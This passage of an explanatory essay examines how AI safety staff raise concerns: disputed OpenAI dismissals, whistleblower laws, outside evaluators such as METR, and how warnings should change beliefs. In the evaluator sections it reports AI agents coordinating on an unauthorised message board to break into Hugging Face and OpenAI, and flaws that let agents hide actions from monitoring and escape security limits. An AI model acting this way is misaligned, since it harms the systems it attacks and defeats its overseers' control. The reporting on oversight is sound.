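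| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by accident |

Balesni and Korbak add that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says she told the executive within minutes of opening the message and did not share its contents. In posts quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and Korbak said nobody had put the reasons in writing. All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

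OpenAI gives a different account. A spokesperson first said that the three researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (*Wall Street Journal*, reproduced by thezvi). On 9 October, after the researchers published their letter, OpenAI's research leaders said that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything the letter described. They wrote that OpenAI was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and had supported the three in challenging its ideas (full statement in ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026).

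OpenAI later told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself. If so, OpenAI must have objected to something else Wang did, but it has not said publicly what. The research leaders said that OpenAI usually keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would settle anything.

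### How the leak hurt the people suspected of it

Korbak and colleagues claim they had no motive to leak, because the article "undermined our own work on cross-company limits". They were trying to get several developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

They did not explain exactly how the article did this, but it probably made rivals less likely to forgo the technique. As with a slowdown, few companies would hold back unless their rivals did, and after 1 September every rival could read that OpenAI had apparently already used such a technique and gained a stronger model from it. Even if the story was wrong, rivals could not be sure. The article also gave OpenAI's executives a new reason to distrust employees who discussed model designs with outsiders, and Balesni had to have such discussions to negotiate an agreement.

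E. E. Schattschneider warned that newcomers change a dispute, and here that applies even to newcomers on the same side. A leaker who wanted to stop unreadable models could have harmed colleagues who were privately pursuing the same aim. Safety staff who bargain quietly depend on the discretion of everyone else who knows about the problem, and they may not know who those people are.

The claim makes it less likely that the three were the source, but doesn't rule it out. Someone in their position might have decided that the negotiations were failing and that public pressure would work better, or might have expected the article to do less damage than it did. Their argument depends on what they expected before publication, which only they know.

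### What nobody has proved

OpenAI suspected that an employee had told Greenblatt something secret about the company's model designs and that he had passed it to The Information. No public evidence supports either claim. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. Even if that is true, an employee could still have broken OpenAI's rules by telling him too much, but the three deny that as well. OpenAI's published statements accuse them of mishandling information, but not of supplying the article.

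Each account may be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule in a way that OpenAI would have overlooked in less outspoken employees. Balesni, quoted in The Hans India, hoped that the explanation was merely "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. This is plausible, since a company can punish the wrong people without meaning to silence anyone.

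The three also denied telling the media about their dismissals, and complained of rumours about a memo to the board that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four organisations that signed agreements with it in November. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often choose which employees the assessors spoke to.

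The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired others who raised concerns or talked to oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who shared safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but they were then in the minority in the House and could not force the company to answer. No public reply from OpenAI has come to light, nor has any lawsuit by the researchers, which might have required both sides to produce evidence.

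### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on safety in the superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI had carried out an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Sam Altman.

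Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. OpenAI then gave him a warning. It later fired him, officially because he had sent a brainstorming document about safety to three outside researchers for comments months earlier. He said he had removed anything sensitive, and that sharing such documents was normal at the time.

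He also claimed that investigators asked him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi quotes his most serious allegation, that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo. If OpenAI did say this, it admitted that the memo contributed to his dismissal.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security. No public document settles whether his concerns led to his departure.

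In both disputes, OpenAI said that a researcher had mishandled information, and the researcher replied that he had followed the company's customs when he consulted outsiders. But Aschenbrenner could name the document that OpenAI held against him, so readers could judge whether sharing it was serious. thezvi suspects that Aschenbrenner's case may have influenced how OpenAI handled the later one, because telling him exactly what he had done wrong had made the company look worse.

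### The employer's case

The internal design of an AI model can give its developer a lead worth billions of dollars, and a competitor that learns of it can copy the idea without stealing any files. Anthropic has told its staff to cooperate with METR but still doesn't allow them to share model designs. OpenAI was therefore not unusual in treating a suspected leak about Astra's design as serious.

OpenAI had other reasons to be nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a Saudi national a few weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms. In October OpenAI said that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple replied that it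 had investigated and found no confidential OpenAI information. Neither allegation involved safety staff, but a security team that believed both would probably investigate the next suspected leak more aggressively.

Disappearing messages make leaks harder to investigate. If an employee's messages with a suspected leaker have vanished, the company cannot check what they discussed, or tell whether the employee used the setting to protect confidential work or to hide a leak. An employer can reasonably require staff to keep work conversations on approved systems. It has a weaker case for treating missing messages as evidence of guilt, particularly if many employees use the same setting.

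OpenAI itself has objected to an employer reading personal messages. After Apple sued it over trade secrets in July 2026, OpenAI complained that the lawsuit depended on Apple's unauthorised monitoring of a former employee's messages, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. That employee had already left Apple, whereas the three researchers still worked for OpenAI, whose officers asked them to unlock their phones. Even so, someone who could lose her job may not feel free to refuse.

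The employer's strongest safety argument is probably the need for trust. Managers are more willing to show safety staff an embarrassing test result if they expect it to stay inside the company. They may also admit an outside evaluator more readily if employees have kept earlier secrets. A leak can make them cautious with everyone, including people who would never speak to a reporter. The researchers largely accepted this. They said they had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and they asked OpenAI for clear rules, not permission to disclose whatever they liked.

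These arguments justify having rules about secrets and dismissing people who deliberately break them. They apply most strongly to technical designs and less well to a finding that a model is dangerous, because a rival could not use that finding to build a better product. They cannot show whether this particular decision was fair. An employer may keep its evidence private to protect its staff and its secrets, or because the evidence is poor.

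### How often employers retaliate

The most widely cited study of retaliation, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the company did not expose itself, employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, 7 per cent.

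Among the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed because they exposed the fraud. This figure is based on allegations by at most about two dozen people. It also leaves out employees who complained quietly and kept their jobs, because the study began with frauds that became public.

Surveys of ordinary employees give very different figures for how often people who report misconduct face retaliation. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears appeals from American civil servants, surveyed federal employees in 2010. Roughly a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified said they had suffered reprisals or threats, about the same proportion as in 1992. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an association for people who run corporate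 ethics programmes, reported that 79 per cent of American employees who reported misconduct in 2020 had experienced retaliation, up from 44 per cent in 2017. Such a large rise in three years suggests that the figure depends heavily on what the survey counts as retaliation, which can range from being snubbed to being dismissed.

All three studies mostly concern wrongdoing, while many AI safety disputes concern decisions that are legal but that a tester considers reckless. Employers may find it easier to defend dismissing such a tester, who cannot point to a broken law. However, experienced AI researchers can usually find another job more easily than a hospital clerk or a bookkeeper. Of the six named insiders in AIWI's catalogue, one still works for the company concerned and three have founded organisations that hold AI companies to account.

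Employers can also use money to discourage people from speaking out. AIWI reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares, or 85 per cent of his family's wealth, when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Rewards can encourage people to speak up despite the danger. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of what the government recovers, but only 14 per cent in other industries. An AI tester who warns about a release that breaks no law, however, cannot expect such a payment.

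### The effect on those who stay

A dismissal can lead staff who were never accused of anything to keep quiet because they have seen others punished. This chilling effect may matter more to safety than the loss of three researchers, because the company could hear less from everyone else.

Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that his former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to outside organisations. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a chilling effect on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. All three had left OpenAI on bad terms, and their accounts were partly second-hand. But frightened employees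 are unlikely to say so under their own names, so better evidence would be hard to get.

People also keep quiet at work when nobody has lost a job. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their superiors. OpenAI's dismissals can therefore explain only part of any silence there. A fair test of their effect would compare how often staff raised concerns before and after October 2026. Outsiders cannot count the reports to OpenAI's hotline, though the company perhaps could.

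Some insiders kept talking after the dismissals. Axios published their anonymous warnings several weeks later, in November. This fits AIWI's observation that anonymous disclosures are now much more common than named ones. If employees conclude that talking to an evaluator can get them fired, some may decide that a reporter is safer, because the employer does not know about the conversation. OpenAI would then have made the kind of leak it was investigating more likely. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and some of the people who spoke to Axios may have worked only at Anthropic.

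Unclear rules can silence more people than strict ones. Suppose a researcher will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of dismissal to talk to an outside expert, and that ten useful conversations come up in a year. If a written rule forbids two and protects the rest, she has eight. If there is no clear rule and she believes each conversation carries a 2 per cent risk, she has none, even though her employer might have been happy with most of them.

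One of the main requests from Korbak and colleagues was that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that if people could lose their jobs in October for conduct OpenAI had considered normal in September, everyone there would have to guess what was allowed. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader said that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. thezvi was pleased but pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and thought that the rules it wrote would be an early test of whether it did.

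## Lawful and permitted ways to reach outsiders

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The law mostly does not provide such rules. Whistleblower laws protect people according to what they disclose and whom they tell, and the protected recipients are usually managers and officials. A conversation with METR may therefore have no more protection than one with a reporter.

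### Whom the law lets staff tell

The main American law written with AI safety staff in mind is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers employees of companies that train the largest models, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", to a superior, a colleague with authority to fix the problem, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk, which Anthropic copied into its draft bill, are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

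Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. A tester can use this channel if her manager has ignored or withheld her findings, though a company can release several models between quarterly reports.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the kind of dispute this rule is meant for. In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns.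 The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. But SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because harm to children from a chatbot is unlikely to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

Congress has considered a broader law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies, whatever their job. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. As introduced, the bill protects reports to a superior, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress, and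 does not mention the press. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Another pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could displace California's law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's office expected the bill to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Its effect on SB 53's protections for employees is unclear.

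European law protects people who go to the press, under certain conditions. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people in companies and public bodies who have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken EU law in certain fields. They can report inside the organisation or go straight to a public authority. They can go public if they have told an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, normally three months. They can also go public at once if they reasonably believe the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach or might expose them to retaliation. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

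Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 goes further in one respect, because the worker does not have to allege that anyone has broken a law. She only has to reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that disclosing this is in the public interest. She can tell her employer, or a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its field. Members of the House of Commons have been on that list since 2014, but no regulator on it deals specifically with AI.

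A British worker who gives information to a reporter must meet stricter tests. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must normally also have raised the matter with her employer or a listed regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes some of these conditions for an exceptionally serious failure. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so Google DeepMind's ban on criticism could not lawfully have stopped former staff from making one.

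### Officials and the MacLean ruling

Most American civil servants have stronger rights to speak to the press than anyone at an AI company. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects disclosures to anyone about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It does not protect public disclosures if a statute specifically prohibits them or an executive order requires secrecy for reasons of defence or foreign affairs. Civil servants can still take such information to an inspector general.

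In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court decided how far the first exception reaches. Robert MacLean was an air marshal, an armed officer who guards passenger flights. In July 2003, his agency briefed marshals about a possible hijacking plot and then cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save on hotel bills. MacLean complained without success to a supervisor and the inspector general's office, then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the cancellations within a day.

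The agency fired MacLean in 2006, after learning that he was the source. It argued that its own regulations prohibited him from disclosing such information. The court ruled seven to two in his favour because a regulation does not count as a "law" under the act. Otherwise, any agency could cancel the act's protection by writing a rule against embarrassing disclosures.

An instruction to stop publishing model assessments therefore does not by itself remove the protection of staff at the American AI centre. A tester who gives a reporter a developer's trade secrets is probably in a worse position, because a statute makes that a crime. A classified result falls under the second exception. MacLean waited almost nine years after his dismissal for the ruling. Most civil servants must first appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which had too few members to decide any appeals between January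 2017 and March 2022.

| Employee and law | Manager | Regulator or other authority | Legislator | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at a large developer, California's SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Unclear | Unprotected |
| AI company staff, proposed federal act | Would be protected | Would be protected | Would be protected | Unprotected |
| Staff in the EU, Whistleblower Directive | Protected | Protected | Conditionally protected | Conditionally protected |
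| Staff in Britain, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Protected | Protected within its field | Protected (members of the Commons) | Conditionally protected |
| US civil servants, Whistleblower Protection Act | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected, unless a statute or secrecy order forbids it |

Every entry assumes that the law covers the type of information involved. "Unclear" in the first row means that SB 53 does not specify whether a "federal authority" includes a member of Congress.

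A legislature can also subpoena an employee to testify. An employee who answers a subpoena is obeying the law, and a confidentiality agreement does not excuse her from appearing. This route may become more important in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who will soon control both houses of Congress, are promising to investigate AI companies. But the employee cannot issue the subpoena herself, so somebody has to tell the committee that she is worth calling.

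### A dangerous release that breaks no law

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can guide an unskilled user through shutting down a hospital's computers. She thinks releasing the model would be reckless but knows of no law against it. Whether she is protected if she tells outsiders depends mainly on where she works.

In California, SB 53 may not protect even a report to her own manager. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and in this case a person is directing it. If the model instead gave expert help with a biological weapon that could kill 100 people, she could safely tell her manager or the attorney general. In either case, she should check the company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the release may break the law if the company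 skipped a test it had promised to run.

Under the proposed federal act, the danger she reported would have to be substantial and specific, and the company would have to have failed to respond appropriately, but there would not have to be 50 potential victims. A court would have to decide what "appropriately" means, since the executive would say that he had read her report and disagreed with it.

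A tester in Paris has to connect her warning to a breach of EU law. This may be easier than it sounds, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. She can still be protected if she is wrong about the breach, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe it happened. A tester in London can rely on the danger to patients, whether or not the company has broken a law. If she tells her employer and nothing happens, she may be able to go to a reporter, but she will have to persuade an employment tribunal that this was reasonable.

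At the American government centre, the tester could tell a reporter about a substantial and specific danger if she left out trade secrets and classified results, though that might leave her with little to say. Her case would be stronger if she were exposing her own agency's conduct, such as suppressing the result, because the act was written to expose government misconduct and excludes most disagreements that are only about policy.

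None of these laws requires anyone to delay the release. If an employer punishes a tester, they can get her reinstated or compensated, though often only years later. In California and under the proposed federal act, she loses this protection if she takes her warning to the outsiders best able to put public pressure on the executive before the launch.

### Outsiders the employer lets in

An employer can permit outside scrutiny before anything leaks, and in 2026 the largest AI companies did so regularly. METR's list of publications for the year includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and pre-release evaluations of a model from each company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue, and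 all four companies took part.

Such work needs staff to find the records and explain what they mean. Talking to outsiders is an ordinary duty for those assigned to it. It can still be risky, as Korbak's dismissal in October 2026 suggests, because their permission covers only some subjects and methods.

#### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on site at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They read about 1,300 records of the actions and reasoning of OpenAI's agents, as well as messages the agents had left for one another on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

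OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to stay two days, but they spent six days there over three visits. The second visit dealt with questions they had raised in their first private report. After they wrote in their second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI arranged the third visit and gave them a fuller set of records.

The investigators had much less influence over what they investigated. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation was to answer seven specific questions. It did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation, or its plans for preventing another attack.

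OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR said at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, though its reputation would suffer if the statement turned out to be untrue.

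METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to be lenient even without pressure from the company.

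#### OpenAI's pilot

METR and Redwood ran a second exercise at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them computers that could not leave the building.

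The evaluators discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, and another way they might escape security limits. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October because the evaluators had agreed to publish nothing more detailed. Unlike in some earlier work, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

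A company has good reason not to publish instructions for evading its monitoring until it has fixed the monitoring. But the same terms would have let OpenAI hide a finding that was merely embarrassing, and an outsider reading the summary could not tell which reason explained an omission.

### The negotiations over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". Lawyers and security teams then had to write contracts with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. As a precaution, one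 proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said it had told familiar evaluators that they would decide what to conclude and publish, but that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not ask to approve whole reports and normally removed only confidential information.

On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement that was much better for METR than those early demands. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can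 require narrow redactions. METR may object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

The first Reuters story appeared that same week, but it probably didn't cause the change in Anthropic's position. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the position had already shifted by 8 October. Before the story appeared, Amodei's promise had made the earlier demands hard to defend, and more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions. The company may also have known that reporters were asking questions.

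Other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters describes three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is at the third level. Anthropic decides who moves up, which may make a new evaluator cautious about its first report.

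OpenAI's November agreements also left the company considerable control. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of the four evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. The projects were short, the evaluators could not read OpenAI's Slack, and none of them would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments. METR's first assessment covered a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader. Mikita Balesni had seen evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's promise.

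The terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, matter most for staff who hope to publicise a warning through an evaluator. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it heard, which could identify the employee who said it.

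### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971 to give dissenters a hearing without a leak. Many diplomats disagreed with the Vietnam War at the time and thought their superiors suppressed bad news. An employee could write a message objecting to a foreign policy, and nobody in the chain of command was allowed to block it. The message went to the secretary of state's Policy Planning Staff, which had two working days to acknowledge it and normally 30 to 60 to send a substantive reply. The rules forbade retaliation.

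Diplomats have usually sent only a handful of dissent messages a year. Few are known to have changed a policy, and nobody has published a reliable count, since most stay secret and a secretary of state who takes the advice need not say where it came from. One of the first and most famous was sent in April 1971, when Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded a protest by 20 American officials against their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger kept supporting Pakistan, and Blood lost his post.

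The historian Hannah Gurman argued in *The Other Plumbers Unit* (2011) that the channel also served to contain dissent and prevent leaks. Her title refers to the "plumbers", the Nixon White House team set up to stop leaks. On this view, a diplomat who can dissent securely and expect a reply is less likely to call a reporter.

Some messages leaked anyway. In June 2016 newspapers obtained one in which 51 officials called for American air strikes against the Syrian government. John Kerry, the secretary of state, met some of the signatories, but President Obama did not order the strikes. In January 2017 a draft protest against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries reached the press before anyone had submitted it. About 1,000 people eventually signed it. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "either get with the program or they can go".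 Courts soon blocked the ban in response to lawsuits rather than the message.

A third leak followed the fall of Kabul in August 2021. In July, about two dozen embassy officials had sent a message warning that the Afghan government could collapse quickly and urging the department to speed up the evacuation. After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the message, Congress spent months in 2023 trying to get it. Secretary Antony Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would stop using the channel if they expected others to read their messages. He finally let members of one committee see it with the names removed. The leak came too late to change the evacuation, but it showed that senior officials had received a clear warning.

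An AI company could copy the parts that work, and SB 53's quarterly reports to directors already resemble them. A tester could be sure that a senior executive had received her warning and that a record of it existed. The record would make it riskier for the executive to go ahead, because he could not claim ignorance after an accident. But a reply that takes 30 working days would come too late for a launch a week away, and the executive could still read the warning and go ahead.

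### Who chooses what outsiders see

Authorised disclosure gives a tester the most leverage when the company has committed to it in advance. If she knows that METR will review next month's risk report, she can tell the executive that METR will probably ask about the failed safeguards, without breaking a rule or mentioning the press. In the threshold model, the chance of blame rises, and the executive can stop without losing face because nobody has leaked.

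An authorised report can also have a larger effect than most leaks. The Hindustan Times reported that Jacob Coxon called METR's account of the break-in "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him and resigned from Anthropic days later. METR's account alarmed people across the industry even though OpenAI had chosen the dates and removed some of the text.

But the tester has this leverage only over what the evaluators are allowed to examine. METR investigated what the agents had done, so it did not cover the warnings about poor monitoring that two OpenAI employees had reportedly given executives months earlier. The public learned of those warnings from a newspaper. An employer will probably find it easier to let outsiders study a model's misbehaviour than to let them study whether executives ignored their staff, which is what most disputes between safety staff and their superiors are about.

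The employer has the least control when several companies open themselves to the same evaluator, or when evaluators can say publicly what a company refused to show them. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows such disclosures, while OpenAI's summer pilot did not let the evaluators disclose redactions on their own. Staff still lack confidentiality. The day before the Anthropic announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees. An evaluator could then report that, say, eight of ten testers thought a release unsafe, without telling the company which eight.

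## Whether going public makes safety staff more or less believed

Going public can make a tester more credible to a senator but less credible to the executive who overruled the tester. If METR reported that eight of ten testers thought a release was unsafe, a senator would have to decide how much to trust their opinion without being able to repeat their tests. The executive can read the results himself, and may be more interested in why his staff talked to an outsider.

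Climate scientists face a similar problem. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 of them, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear of losing the confidence of other scientists, who alone can check whether the work is objective. At an AI company, some of the people best able to check a warning are managers whom it embarrasses.

### How far a complaint should change someone's mind

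Suppose the senator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's new model is seriously dangerous, and then learns that an employee has complained anonymously. Employees complain about safe models too, so she needs to know how much more often they complain about dangerous ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 have a dangerous model. Someone complains anonymously at 40 of those 100 companies and at 180 of the other 900, so a complaint is twice as likely at a dangerous company. But only 40 of the 220 complaints come from dangerous companies, so a senator who hears of one should raise the estimated chance that the company's model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

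Public resignations are rarer. If one occurs at ten of the dangerous companies and nine of the safe ones, it is ten times as likely at a dangerous company, because there are nine times as many safe companies. Ten of the 19 resignations, about 53 per cent, would be justified.

The rule behind both results is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

**odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio**

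The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the news is if the danger is real than if it is not. A 10 per cent chance of danger means odds of 1 to 9. An anonymous complaint with a ratio of 2 changes the odds to 2 to 9, and a resignation with a ratio of 10 changes them to 10 to 9.

| What the senator learns | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who always complains has complained | 1 | 10% |
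| An anonymous employee has complained | 2 | 18% |
| Five employees have repeated one colleague's complaint | 2 | 18% |
| An employee has publicly resigned | 10 | 53% |
| Five employees have complained independently | 32 | 78% |

The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because outsiders rarely learn about complaints that turned out to be mistaken. Still, the example shows why a rare act like a public resignation can be persuasive even though the senator can learn little from its absence. Ninety of the 100 dangerous companies have no public resignation, so a company without one still has about a 9 per cent chance of having a dangerous model.

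#### The employee who always complains

Someone who complains about every release gives a senator no reason to change her mind about any particular one. He may be right, but he would have made the same complaint if he were wrong. Companies sometimes encourage this view of their critics. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, they may dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or just a disgruntled employee.

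The accusation can weaken the complaint even if it only creates doubt about the source. If the senator thinks there is an even chance that the anonymous source complains about everything, her estimate should rise from 10 per cent to only about 11.5 per cent. The company has then removed most of the complaint's effect without disputing any facts about the model.

Staff can protect their credibility by disagreeing with other critics they think are wrong. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, a commentator quoted by thezvi observed that the three had defended the company against criticism they considered unfair or overblown. An employee with that record is harder to discount as someone who would have complained anyway.

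The same test applies to an employer's assurances, such as OpenAI's statement that it agreed with the dismissed researchers' recommendations. According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record in earlier disputes. This is an impression of what AI commentators were writing, and is weak evidence of what the public thought.

#### Two dozen sources or one

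Five employees who each discover a problem separately are much more persuasive than five who heard about it from the same colleague. The second group gives the senator only one independent observation, so her estimate should stay near 18 per cent.

The Axios report of November 2026 relied on more than two dozen people. If their accounts had been independent, each with a likelihood ratio of only 2, the odds would have risen to almost two million to one, which is more certainty than any sensible reader should have. Mills described her sources as familiar with the companies' internal debates, which leaves open how many had run the tests and how many had only read about them. The sources came from more than one company, so they were probably not all repeating a single rumour. Reporters could help readers by saying how many of their sources saw the evidence themselves.

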